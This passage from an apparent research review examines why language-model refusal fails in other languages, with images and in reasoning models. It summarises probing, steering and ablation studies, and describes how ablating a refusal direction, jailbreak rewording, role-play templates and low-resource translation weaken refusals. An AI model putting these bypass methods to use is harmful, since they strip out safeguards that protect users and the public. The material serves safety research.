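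*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. The refusal signal was similar while both kinds of model read a harmful request, but in the reasoning models it fell at the first generated token, where the reasoning begins. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

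Both studies included these two models, so the difference probably comes from how they measured the signal. Yang and colleagues used directions taken from the chat models, while Yin and colleagues trained their probe on final tokens. The signal could also fall at the start, recover during the reasoning, and fall again at the end. The safety-related word, like a restored refusal opening, might help whatever the cause, so its success doesn't identify the cause. Most of the reasoning began with a word like "Okay" even when the model went on to refuse, so an agreeable first token doesn't determine whether the model complies.

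In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), steering a reasoning model and letting it rewrite its chain of thought produced 94% compliance. Removing the steering but keeping a compliant chain of thought still produced 48%. The written reasoning therefore carries part of the decision, and a probe on activations at a few template tokens would miss it.

Without using probes, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, cut a chain of thought after each sentence, let the model finish it ten times, and scored the answers for compliance. The outcome becomes fixed at the point where the answers stop varying. In a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this often happened after the first sentence. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reasoning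 about safety rules, the outcome settled more gradually.

Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts per model on which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, so these patterns don't describe typical requests. Their method still suits transfer experiments because it requires no base model and no access to activations, though the experimenter must be able to make the model continue from a given point. Running it on matched prompts would show whether the outcome becomes fixed at the same stage in English and in Swahili. If refusal becomes fixed halfway through the reasoning in English, but compliance becomes fixed in the first sentence in Swahili, the experimenter knows which part of the reasoning to examine. With ten completions, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 points either way, which is too wide to locate the change on a single prompt.

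## Measuring harm recognition and refusal separately inside the model

None of the tests so far can distinguish the recognition version of mismatched generalisation from the action version. Doing so requires reading from the activations whether the request is harmful and, separately, whether the model is about to refuse it.

### Why the test needs four groups of prompts

Studies that look for a harmfulness or refusal direction usually compare only refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so the direction they find could reflect either harm or refusal. Yin and colleagues' refusal probe has the same weakness.

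In a made-up model, harm moves the activation 4 units along one axis and refusal moves it 3 units along a perpendicular axis. The average refused harmful request sits at (4, 3) and the average answered harmless request at (0, 0). Projecting these points onto the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one gives scores of 5 and 0. Harmful requests that the model answered, at (4, 0), score 3.2, and harmless requests that it refused, at (0, 3), score 1.8. With a cut-off halfway, at 2.5, the direction sorts requests by harm.

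If harm moves the activation by 3 and refusal by 4, the original two groups still score 5 and 0. But answered harmful requests now score 1.8 and refused harmless ones 3.2, so the direction sorts requests by refusal. Only the extra groups distinguish these two models.

Write μ for the average activation of a group, with H for harmful, N for harmless, R for refused and A for answered. Then

harmfulness direction = [(μ_HR − μ_NR) + (μ_HA − μ_NA)] / 2

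refusal direction = [(μ_HR − μ_HA) + (μ_NR − μ_NA)] / 2.

These are the formulas from the two-by-two test of surface cues, with average activations in place of refusal rates. They give each group equal weight, however many prompts it contains. If the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones, subtracting the average activation for all harmless requests from the average for all harmful ones gives the effect of harm plus 93% of the effect of refusal. This probably helps explain why Gupta and colleagues' two constructions gave such similar directions.

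### The procedure

1. Run each request several times and sort it into one of the four groups.
2. Record the activations at every layer, at the last few token positions before the answer.
3. Split the requests into three sets, for computing directions, for choosing a layer and position, and for the final test.
4. Compute both directions at each layer and position, and choose the best on the second set.
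5. On the third set, calculate the AUC for harm among answered requests only, and again among refused requests only.
6. Steer along each direction, ablate it, and see what happens to the answers.

Each request has to be run several times because the activations at the end of a prompt are the same whichever answer the model samples. A request that the model refuses half the time would put identical activations in both the refused and the answered groups. It is better to keep only requests that the model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers.

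The separate set for choosing a layer guards against lucky results. A model with 32 layers and five candidate positions offers 160 choices. With 50 prompts in each of two groups, the AUC of a useless direction varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.06, so the best of 160 independent ones would reach about 0.65. (Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller.)

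Step 5 holds refusal fixed while harm varies. If a harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests even among those the model answered, it reflects more than whether the model will refuse.

Step 6 uses a direction v of length one. Steering adds αv to the activation h, where α sets the strength, and ablation removes the component of h along v, leaving h − (h·v)v. Steering shows whether the direction is enough to change an answer, and ablation shows whether the model depends on it.

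### Two token positions that carry different information

Zhao and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first removed the template tokens between the request and the answer, then counted how often the models refused harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This fits Leong and colleagues' patching results, although some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. Zhao and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a confused answer would count as compliance.

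They then compared the last token of the request with the last template token. At each position they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and of answered harmless ones, giving two centres. For a new activation h they calculated

score = cos(h, refused harmful centre) − cos(h, answered harmless centre),

where cos is the cosine similarity. A positive score places the request nearer the refused harmful centre. The informative cases were the two groups left out of the centres.

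These two groups are the basis for the finding above that the first position sorts requests by harm and the second by refusal. At the last token of the request, answered harmful requests mostly scored positive and refused harmless ones negative, and at the last template token the signs reversed. In Llama 2 this happened only in later layers. These two sign patterns match the two cases in the made-up example, but they occur at different positions in the same model. Of the positions tested, only the last token of the request sorted both groups by harm in all three models.

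The prompts came from different collections and differ in form as well as harm. Many of the refused harmful requests are commands, such as an instruction to write a tutorial, while the refused harmless ones came from *XSTest* and are mostly questions. A direction that distinguished commands from questions could produce some of the sorting by harm, but it would not easily explain why the same prompts sort the other way a few tokens later.

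The reply-inversion test gives stronger evidence because recognizing harm and refusing lead to opposite replies. The researchers placed each request inside the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They then steered the model along either a harmfulness direction, taken from the last token of the request, or a refusal direction, taken from the last token of the template.

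| Change to the activations | Reply about a harmless request | Reply about a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Harmfulness direction, added for harmless requests and subtracted for harmful ones | Shifts to "Certainly" | Shifts to "No" |
| Refusal direction, added for harmless requests and subtracted for harmful ones | Mostly stays "No" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Adding the harmfulness direction, but generally not the refusal direction, changed the model's verdict. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests also made the models refuse more of them, up to 94% in Llama 3 but far fewer in the other two. This suggests that the harmfulness direction doesn't simply make models more likely to agree.

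The comparison isn't perfectly even because the two conditions change different tokens as well as adding different directions. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including those in the template. Both directions also come from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so each may partly represent the other property. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, which suggests that the overlap is small.

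This method can distinguish different kinds of failure. In the successful jailbreaks Zhao and colleagues examined, persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm score below zero, which resembles a recognition failure. Nonsense suffixes and role-play templates mostly lowered the refusal score, while the harm score often stayed high, which fits the action version.

### Whether a probe reads harm or wording

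A probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly without having learned anything about harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but identified between 0% and 43.4% of the harmful prompts from two other collections.

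A shifted threshold can't explain the worst of these failures. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, one probe flagged 10.2% of the prompts in an unfamiliar harmless dataset and none in an unfamiliar harmful one. The probe was trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions, and the new harmful prompts were mostly instructions, so it had probably learned to distinguish questions from instructions.

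To test this kind of explanation, Wang and colleagues first used a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases. It reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original collections, so the task didn't require any understanding of harm. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, turning a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes trained on the originals correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on sentence patterns. They also relied on alarming words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in *XSTest*.

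These results count against the probes rather than the models. When asked directly whether prompts were safe or unsafe, three of the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful ones. A probe's failure in a new language or with images is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't recognise harm there. Asking the model is a useful check, although it might recognise harm when asked but miss it when responding to the request.

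Zhao and colleagues met the same problem when they turned their harm score into a detector. On text from a content-moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught between 20.0% and 50.9% of harmful examples, depending on the category. Adding a small number of harmful examples from that dataset raised this to between 83.3% and 94.7%. But since they added no harmless examples from it, the detector may have learned to recognise the dataset rather than harm. The Llama 2 version caught at least 79.8% in every category without the extra examples, but it may just flag most unfamiliar text, since it correctly labelled only 35.3% of safe prompts from another dataset.

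### More than one direction

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). That study found one direction for each model by subtracting average activations. Ablating this direction at every layer and position effectively stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later results suggest that one direction can control refusal without fully describing it.

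Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 categories of prompts in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories involved harm, and others covered requests that were ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2, and a few were nearly at right angles.

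They then steered along each direction on a test set of 50 prompts from each of the four groups. All 11 directions in Gemma 2, and 10 of the 11 in both Llama 3 and Qwen, made the model refuse at least 85% of the prompts it should decline and at least 85% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. For example, directions from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human.

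This limits what steering can show about why safety training failed to transfer. Adding a refusal direction in the target setting will probably restore refusals whatever caused the failure, much as supplying the first words of a refusal does. The experimenter also needs to test harmless requests to see whether the model still answers them.

Ablation separated the directions better. In Gemma 2, removing a direction derived from a single category turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, while removing one built from all 11 categories turned 81% into answers. Joad and colleagues explain both results with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The categories shared a core set of features, and each also had some of its own. Steering along the selected features reproduced the refusals, while steering along random features had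 a much weaker and less regular effect.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for directions that barely affect one another under ablation. It found several, and each influenced refusal more than random vectors did, though directions found later had weaker effects. If refusal has several independent routes, finding no change in refusal after ablating one harmfulness direction doesn't prove that the model ignores harm, because it may be using another route.

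Models may not represent harm as a single direction either. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with the directions for other kinds of harm. The refusal directions were much more similar, at 0.89. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model reply "No" to the reply-inversion question for every harmful prompt in that category. Subtracting the political campaigning direction did so for only 32% of those prompts, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so for 52%. A transfer experiment should therefore use the same mix of topics in both settings, or a difference in topic could look like a loss of harm recognition.

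### Controls for a transfer experiment

The first step is to balance the prompts for surface cues, because later analysis cannot fully make up for bad training data. The requests from the two-by-two test can be reused here. A word-counting classifier trained on them should score close to 0.5. A much higher score means the wording still predicts the label. The prompts also need to vary in whether the model refuses them, so each cell of the test should ideally contain both refused and answered requests.

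Training a probe in one setting and testing it in another shows whether the harm signal keeps the same form. If a probe trained on English chat works in the target setting, harm is readable there in the same form as in English chat. If that probe fails but one trained in the target setting works on new prompts, the information is present in a different form, which the model's refusal mechanism may be unable to use. If both probes fail and the model also misjudges harm when asked, this supports the explanation that the model doesn't recognize the harm. The same comparison applies to languages and tool use, though each has its own complications.

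Random directions provide a baseline for separation, because two collections of prompts can differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them a little. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) found that random directions had an average AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 for harm in two versions of a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Even good separation doesn't show that a direction controls refusal. In the same study, standard methods found directions with an AUC of up to 0.99, but these directions didn't control refusal. In steering experiments, the random directions should have the same length as the direction being tested, because a large enough push in any direction disrupts the answer.

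Probing the base model shows what was readable before safety training. Wang and colleagues found that probes performed similarly on base models and their trained versions, on familiar and new prompts. Safety training may therefore contribute little to a readable harm signal, which fits the idea that pretraining teaches a model to recognise harm in far more settings than those in which it learns to refuse.

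### Harmful requests with images

Images allow an unusually clean test because an experimenter can add a blank picture without changing the words. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open vision-language model. On 100 harmful instructions, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 15% with text alone to 34% with a blank image, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The paper attributes the rise to a gap between the regions of activation space that images and text occupy. On this view, an image shifts the activations so that harmful and harmless requests become harder to tell apart. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the two kinds of request formed fairly distinct groups with text alone, but the groups blurred when the blank image was added.

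This result is consistent with the recognition version but doesn't rule out weakened refusal, because the measurement came from the last input token, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model mainly represents refusal. If the blank image weakened refusal and left recognition intact, the groups would overlap there too. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a separation that exists in the other several thousand dimensions.

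The paper's remedy suggests that some signal of harm remained. It takes a direction from the text-only part of the model and strengthens the activations along it, but only if the input already scores on the harmful side. With the blank image, this cut unsafe answers from 34% to 6%, so the score must still have picked out most of the harmful requests. To be sure that the score reflected harm, we would also need to know how often harmless requests scored on the harmful side.

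A blank image can't test whether a model notices danger in a picture. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies requests whose text is harmless but whose image makes them dangerous, such as a question about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item" beside a photo of a gun. In a pilot with Qwen3-VL 8B, 98.3% of answers were safe when the text stated the harm, compared with 53.3% when the image conveyed it.

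The researchers read 200 unsafe answers. In half the cases, the image was unsafe by itself, and in the other half, the image and text were harmful only together. 37% of the answers ignored the dangerous element. The other 63% responded to it without raising any safety concern. For example, the model identified a gun and then gave advice about swapping parts.

These figures don't quite measure the share of failures that the recognition version and the action version each explain. An answer can leave out something the model registered. A model that names a gun has understood the picture, but that is only the first step of the chain. It may still not have recognised that the request is harmful, and Xiao and colleagues describe this pattern as a failure to recognise safety implications. So in the 63% of cases, the model did see the object, but either version could still explain the failure.

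They also took measurements inside the model, pairing each unsafe image with two versions of the text that had the same intent, one openly harmful and one harmlessly worded. In the middle layers, the two versions lay close together on an axis for general meaning and far apart on a refusal axis. This shows that explicit wording strengthens refusal, but neither axis measured harm separately, so we can't tell whether the model recognized the harmlessly worded version as harmful.

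They also measured how much attention the model paid to harmful content. When the text was openly harmful, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention paid to text. In failures with unsafe images, the dangerous parts of the image received 2.98% of the attention paid to the image. But these percentages have different baselines, because an image often takes up far more tokens than a short question. In a hypothetical case where one word in ten is harmful and five of 250 image tokens show the danger, evenly spread attention would give them 10% and 2%. Both measured percentages would then be about one and a half times what even attention would give. Adjusting for the number of tokens would make the comparison fairer.

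In the most telling experiment, Xiao and colleagues computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for dangerous image requests that the model answered from the average for openly harmful text that it refused. Adding this vector to the activations for new inputs raised the model's tendency to refuse. At most layers, it did so for harmless image questions too, but at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL and layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B, the increase was much larger for dangerous requests. Because the vector is the same for every input, it can't explain this difference by itself. The model's own activations must have contained information that distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones.

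That favours the action version, or a harm signal too weak to reach the refusal threshold. But the feature that distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones may not have been harm, because the two sets came from different benchmarks and the researchers picked the layers with the largest gap. A refined version of the vector did carry over to a benchmark that they hadn't used to build it. On that benchmark, unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL 8B fell from 46.7% to 19.8%, and the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. A general push towards refusal would not have increased the share of safe and helpful answers.

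Neither image study measured separately at the two token positions that Zhao and colleagues compared. A better experiment would pair each dangerous image with a harmless one of the same kind, such as a gun and a power drill, and keep the text the same. The image would come before the text, so that the last token of the request can carry information from both. A harm probe trained on cue-balanced text would then be applied at that token. If the probe separates the pairs there, but the refusal direction doesn't separate them at the last template token, the model still recognized the harm but refusal didn't follow. If the harm probe fails as well, a second probe trained on other image pairs can show whether the information is missing or is only represented differently.

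## Diagnosing the language gap: unrecognised harm or unused recognition

Two groups ran translated versions of the same prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B and reached different diagnoses. Wang and colleagues, who studied refusal directions in 14 languages, blame weak separation between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts outside English. Aziz and colleagues extended the prompts to 23 languages and found that harmfulness can still be read from the activations where refusal fails, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages.

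### How both can be right

In a variant of the earlier Khmer example, harmful and harmless prompts start further apart. Harmfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1, harmless prompts average 0 in every language, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 4. Translating harmful prompts out of English lowers their average from 6 to 3.

| Invented example | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
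| Average score of harmful prompts | 6 | 3 |
| Harmful refusal rate | 98% | 16% |
| AUC | above 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Silhouette score | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. A prompt's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from its own group and b is its average distance from the other group. The average over all prompts is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

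The distance between the groups has halved but the order of the scores has hardly changed, so it's fair to say both that separation has weakened and that harm is still readable. Refusal collapsed because the threshold stayed at 4.

In this example, recalibrating the threshold to 1.5 would make the model refuse 93% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones. Adding 3 to every score instead would restore the 98% refusal rate on harmful prompts, but the model would then refuse 16% of harmless ones. If the harmful average had fallen to 0.5, the AUC would be 0.64 and no threshold would work well. The practical question is therefore how much of the gap a simple recalibration can close.

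### The evidence for weak separation

Wang and colleagues began by showing that refusal works in much the same way across languages. Ablating a direction taken from English, German, Chinese or Thai made the models answer most harmful requests in the other languages too. In Yoruba, Gemma already answered 57% of harmful requests, and ablating the English direction raised this to 87%. Because the directions were roughly parallel, Wang and colleagues looked for the weakness in how well the models separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

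Their own figures only partly support this.

| Model | Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| | German | 0.22 | 3.5% |
| | Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 0.39 | 9.6% |
| | German | 0.24 | 13.5% |
| | Yoruba | 0.29 | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | English | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| | German | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| | Yoruba | 0.23 | 56.6% |

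In Llama and Qwen, harmful and harmless prompts separate better in Yoruba than in German, yet the models refuse nearly all harmful prompts in German and very few in Yoruba. Weak separation therefore can't fully explain the gap in these two models. Only Gemma shows the expected pattern.

Wang and colleagues took activations from the template tokens after the request. As in the *VLM-GUARD* study, this is a weakness because activations there mainly represent refusal. It is therefore unsurprising that the activations for harmful prompts the models answered lay between those for refused harmful prompts and those for harmless prompts.

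A further test used the difference between the average activations of answered and refused harmful prompts to shift the activations of answered prompts toward those of refused ones. In six languages, the models then answered between 0% and 25% of the requests they had previously answered in full. Because both sets of prompts were harmful, the vector is close to a refusal direction, and the restored refusals are weak evidence about whether the models had failed to recognise the harm or had recognised it without refusing. The test also left out Yoruba.

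The weak-separation explanation fits a newer replication better. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5 14B. The model answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The silhouette scores were 0.36, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.07 respectively, so the model answered more harmful requests in languages with weaker separation, except that Bashkir and Tajik were in reverse order. Adding the English refusal direction cut the share answered to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, though adding it at greater strength might have cut the share further.

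Ivanova also ablated directions taken from the new languages. Ablating the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English refusals, and Ivanova concludes that this direction is too weak or noisy to control refusal in any language. But the model refuses almost nothing in Bashkir, so the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts contains almost no refusal, only harm and whatever else distinguishes the prompts. The ablation would also have little effect if the model registered harm in Bashkir in a form that its refusal mechanism doesn't use.

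### Removing, adding and recalibrating the signal

Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from ten languages with plenty of web text, and chose the layer where ablating it reduced refusal most. Ablation cut refusal of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so refusal there depends on the direction.

They then added the direction to harmful prompts in increasing amounts. In Qwen, refusal recovered in languages with little web text, but it peaked at a larger amount than in English and similar languages. This dose-response curve is more informative than the recovery alone, because many causes would allow a recovery, while lower scores specifically predict that a larger amount is needed.

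The recalibration test measured how many examples it takes to find a working threshold in a new language. One or two harmful and harmless examples often improved classification noticeably. The shared direction with a new threshold also usually beat a direction built from the same few examples. That comparison slightly favours the shared direction, because fitting a threshold means estimating one number from those examples, while building a new direction means estimating thousands.

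Finally, they turned the classifier into a repair. It used ten directions and, in its best version, 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. When it labelled a prompt harmful, the method added the harmfulness direction, and otherwise it ablated the direction. In the invented example, a rule like this with a threshold of 1.5 and a push of 3 would turn every flagged prompt into a refusal. The real results, averaged over six languages with very little web text, varied by model:

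| Model | Harmful refusal rate | Harmless refusal rate | Harmful prompts flagged but still not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 26.2% |

Gemma behaves much like the example. Qwen and Llama still failed to refuse about a quarter of all harmful prompts after the classifier had flagged them and the method had pushed them. For Qwen in Amharic, the figure was 52%. The push was the same size in every language, so some of these failures could have happened because it was too small. Otherwise, something after the harm signal must also be failing, and moving a threshold won't fix that.

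The prompts that the classifier missed don't cleanly measure failed recognition either, because the method removes the harmfulness direction from them, which can prevent a refusal that the unaltered model would have given. Llama's harmful refusal rate, for example, fell from 32.5% to 24.3% when the classifier was calibrated only on the ten languages with plenty of web text. Qwen and Gemma, however, improved without any target-language examples.

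The paper's title calls these action failures, not representation failures. Its latest version draws the narrower conclusion that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of them. The interventions support that conclusion well, but they don't show that this information is as good in other languages as in English, or that failure to act on it is the only problem.

### What a high AUC leaves open

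The reported AUC covers all harmful prompts in a language, including those that the model refused. If the model refuses a share p of them, then

AUC(all) = p × AUC(refused) + (1 − p) × AUC(answered).

Each AUC here measures how well a group of harmful prompts (all, refused or answered) can be distinguished from the same set of harmless prompts. The AUC for refused prompts is at most 1, so the AUC for answered prompts is at least (AUC(all) − p) / (1 − p), where p is the refusal rate on harmful prompts. If the overall AUC is 0.85, Qwen's average refusal rate of 29% implies an AUC of at least 0.79 for answered prompts. Gemma's rate of 70% implies a minimum of only 0.50, which is chance, though its response to recalibration suggests that the true figure is much higher. Reporting the AUC for answered prompts separately would show how readable harm is in those prompts.

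A bigger worry is that the direction may track topic or phrasing instead of harm. The harmful prompts came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so they differ in all three. *False Sense of Security* showed how easily a probe can learn such differences, and many of them would remain after translation. A random direction did worse after the same calibration, but that would also happen if the original direction only distinguished the benchmarks from other prompts.

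It is also unclear how much ability the models have in these languages. To check that steering did no damage, Aziz and colleagues ran a multilingual exam with four options per question. Before steering, Qwen scored 26–28% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, Gemma scored 23–29%, and Llama scored 25–35%. Guessing would score 25%, so there was little ability for steering to damage. Exam questions are harder than a blunt request for a weapon, so these scores don't prove that the models misunderstood the requests. But the refusal judge was told to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so some of the fall in refusal may come from lower ability in these languages rather than from safety training failing to transfer.

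The judge's other errors matter less. A human audit of 600 answers in the six languages found that the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93. Correcting for these errors raises the refusal rate on harmful prompts only from 43.9% to about 45%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The refusal rate on harmless prompts drops from 9.8% to about 4%.

### Small projections on the English direction

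Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether cultural context adds to the problem. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. The speakers also wrote a localised version of each question that kept the harmful intent but used local references and phrasing.

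For each language, the researchers subtracted the average activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. They call the English result a refusal direction, though by construction it is a harmfulness direction. They then calculated how much of it each language retains:

retained share = (r_English · r_target) / (r_English · r_English).

In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the retained share at layer 16 was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Several values were slightly negative. Localising the prompts changed the share by at most about three percentage points, so cultural phrasing is probably not the main reason it is so low.

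Oppong and colleagues take this to mean that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't route them to their safety mechanisms. The retained share alone can't establish that, because it is the product of the cosine similarity between the directions and the length of the target-language difference relative to the English one. If harmful and harmless prompts lie close together, the length is small, which fits the model not recognising the harm. If they lie far apart along some other direction, the cosine is small, which fits the model representing harm in a form that refusal doesn't use.

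Dividing the published shares by the published cosines separates the length of the differences from their direction. For literal translations, the target-language differences are between 28% and 60% as long as the English ones, so the low shares come mostly from the direction, which is often nearly at right angles to the English one. This tentatively suggests that information is present in a different form, but that information need not be about harm. Topic or sentence length could produce such a difference, and averaging over a limited number of prompts adds random length to the differences.

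Oppong and colleagues infer that models understand the concepts because the literal and localised differences are almost identical, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both, and both sets of prompts share a language and a subject, so high similarity would be likely even if a model did not recognise either set as harmful. Native speakers also found repetition, copied prompts and sudden changes of language in the models' answers, so limited language ability is a problem here too. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and note that splitting words into many tokens, especially in Amharic, may distort the measurements.

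The retained share also misses the simplest kind of threshold failure. If every Swahili prompt scored 3 points lower than its English counterpart, many harmful prompts would fall below the threshold, but the share would still be 100% because the calculation subtracts the average score of the harmless prompts. In the invented example at the start of this section, where only the harmful prompts' scores change, the share would be 50%.

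Some of these results conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues. Both groups tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5, at neighbouring layers. Oppong and colleagues found small negative shares for the literal translations, which means that harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above chance in every language. The two findings can't both hold for the same prompts and the same direction, so the difference must come from the prompts, or from using English alone instead of ten languages to build the direction. Testing each group's direction on the other's prompts would be an easy way to find out.

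### Different kinds of linguistic change

The benchmark behind *Minionese* varies both the language and the way prompts are altered. Ifebi and colleagues compared full translation, translation of the harmful phrase alone, a change of script, and repeated machine translation. They made a harmless partner for each of 385 harmful prompts by replacing the harmful phrase and keeping the structure. The paired prompts therefore share sentence patterns, but alarming words still appear mostly in the harmful ones.

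The four changes produced different patterns in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use. With full or repeated translation, the models generally answered more harmful requests in languages with less web text. Translating only the harmful phrase weakened refusal across all four groups of languages. Changing the script had a large effect in some languages and almost none in others, depending mainly on the language's usual script. In Qwen, a few script changes made refusal more common than in English. Qwen may have been responding to unreadable text and not to harm. Measuring refusal rates on the harmless partners would test this.

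Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe in each language to detect harmfulness from the models' activations. In the three groups of languages with more web text, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, even for languages in which refusal often failed. In Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the late layers. These results support the view that harmfulness remains readable in languages with a moderate amount of web text, but that the models lose recognition of it in languages with the least.

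The Yoruba result seems harder to reconcile with the AUCs that Aziz and colleagues report for two of the same models, but the measurements differ in two ways. Aziz and colleagues used middle layers, where a signal can be present even if it is gone in later layers. Their harmful and harmless prompts were also easier to tell apart than matched pairs are. If harm can still be read from the middle layers on matched pairs, the signal is probably present there and lost in later layers. If it can't, the AUCs that Aziz and colleagues report probably depended heavily on differences between the datasets.

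Ifebi and colleagues explain the weaker refusal geometrically. They measured the angle between each language's harmfulness directions and the English ones. It was close to 90 degrees in languages with the least web text, so harm signals in those languages would barely reach the English refusal direction. But it was 40 to 65 degrees even in languages with plenty of web text, where refusal mostly works. Separately trained probes also differ by chance, so the natural baseline would be the angle between two probes trained on different halves of the English data.

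The two studies also disagree about what happens after recognition. Ifebi and colleagues compared the sizes of the harm and refusal signals and found no case in which an adequate harm signal failed to produce refusal. Aziz and colleagues found many prompts that Qwen and Llama still did not refuse after an added push. The interventions by Aziz and colleagues are better evidence here, because Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal tests. Ifebi and colleagues' main internal measurements also cover only full translation, so their explanations of why the other three changes work are still hypotheses.

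### What the language gap says about the three explanations

Mismatched generalisation fits the language evidence best, but which version fits depends on the language. For languages that a model handles moderately well, the evidence favours a harm signal that is present but either too weak or partly unused. For Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, it is still a serious possibility that the model fails to recognise the harm. None of these studies varied the safety-training data, so narrow coverage remains an inference from how much web text a language has, which is a rough guide at best. Results for Swahili in *Minionese* were far worse than for the other languages in its group, while results for Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, were much better than for Bashkir or Tajik.

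These studies tested token-shallow alignment less directly, because they all measured activations before the answer or looked at how it began. They do make one form of it less likely, that the model never learned to begin a refusal in the target language. Wang and colleagues found first tokens that marked refusals even in Yoruba, where Qwen and Gemma began with Yoruba words and Llama began with the English "I". Adding the harmfulness direction also produced refusals in many languages where they had been rare, so in those cases the models could write the opening but an earlier step had failed to trigger it. Shallow training could still explain some of the cases in which Qwen and Llama failed to refuse flagged prompts.

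No one has properly tested surface cues across languages, because translation changes nearly every word and these studies didn't vary wording and harm separately. The closest evidence is the partial translation in *Minionese*. In languages with plenty of web text, Llama answered only about 8% of fully translated harmful requests, but considerably more when only the harmful phrase was translated. If an alarming German word were enough to trigger refusal, it should work in an English sentence as well as a German one. The result therefore counts against the idea that Llama refuses based on a simple list of trigger words, unless word-by-word translation garbled the phrase. The earlier test of putting a cue back could be used here by leaving the alarming phrase in English and translating everything around it.

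## Changing the setting in steps, from chat to tool use

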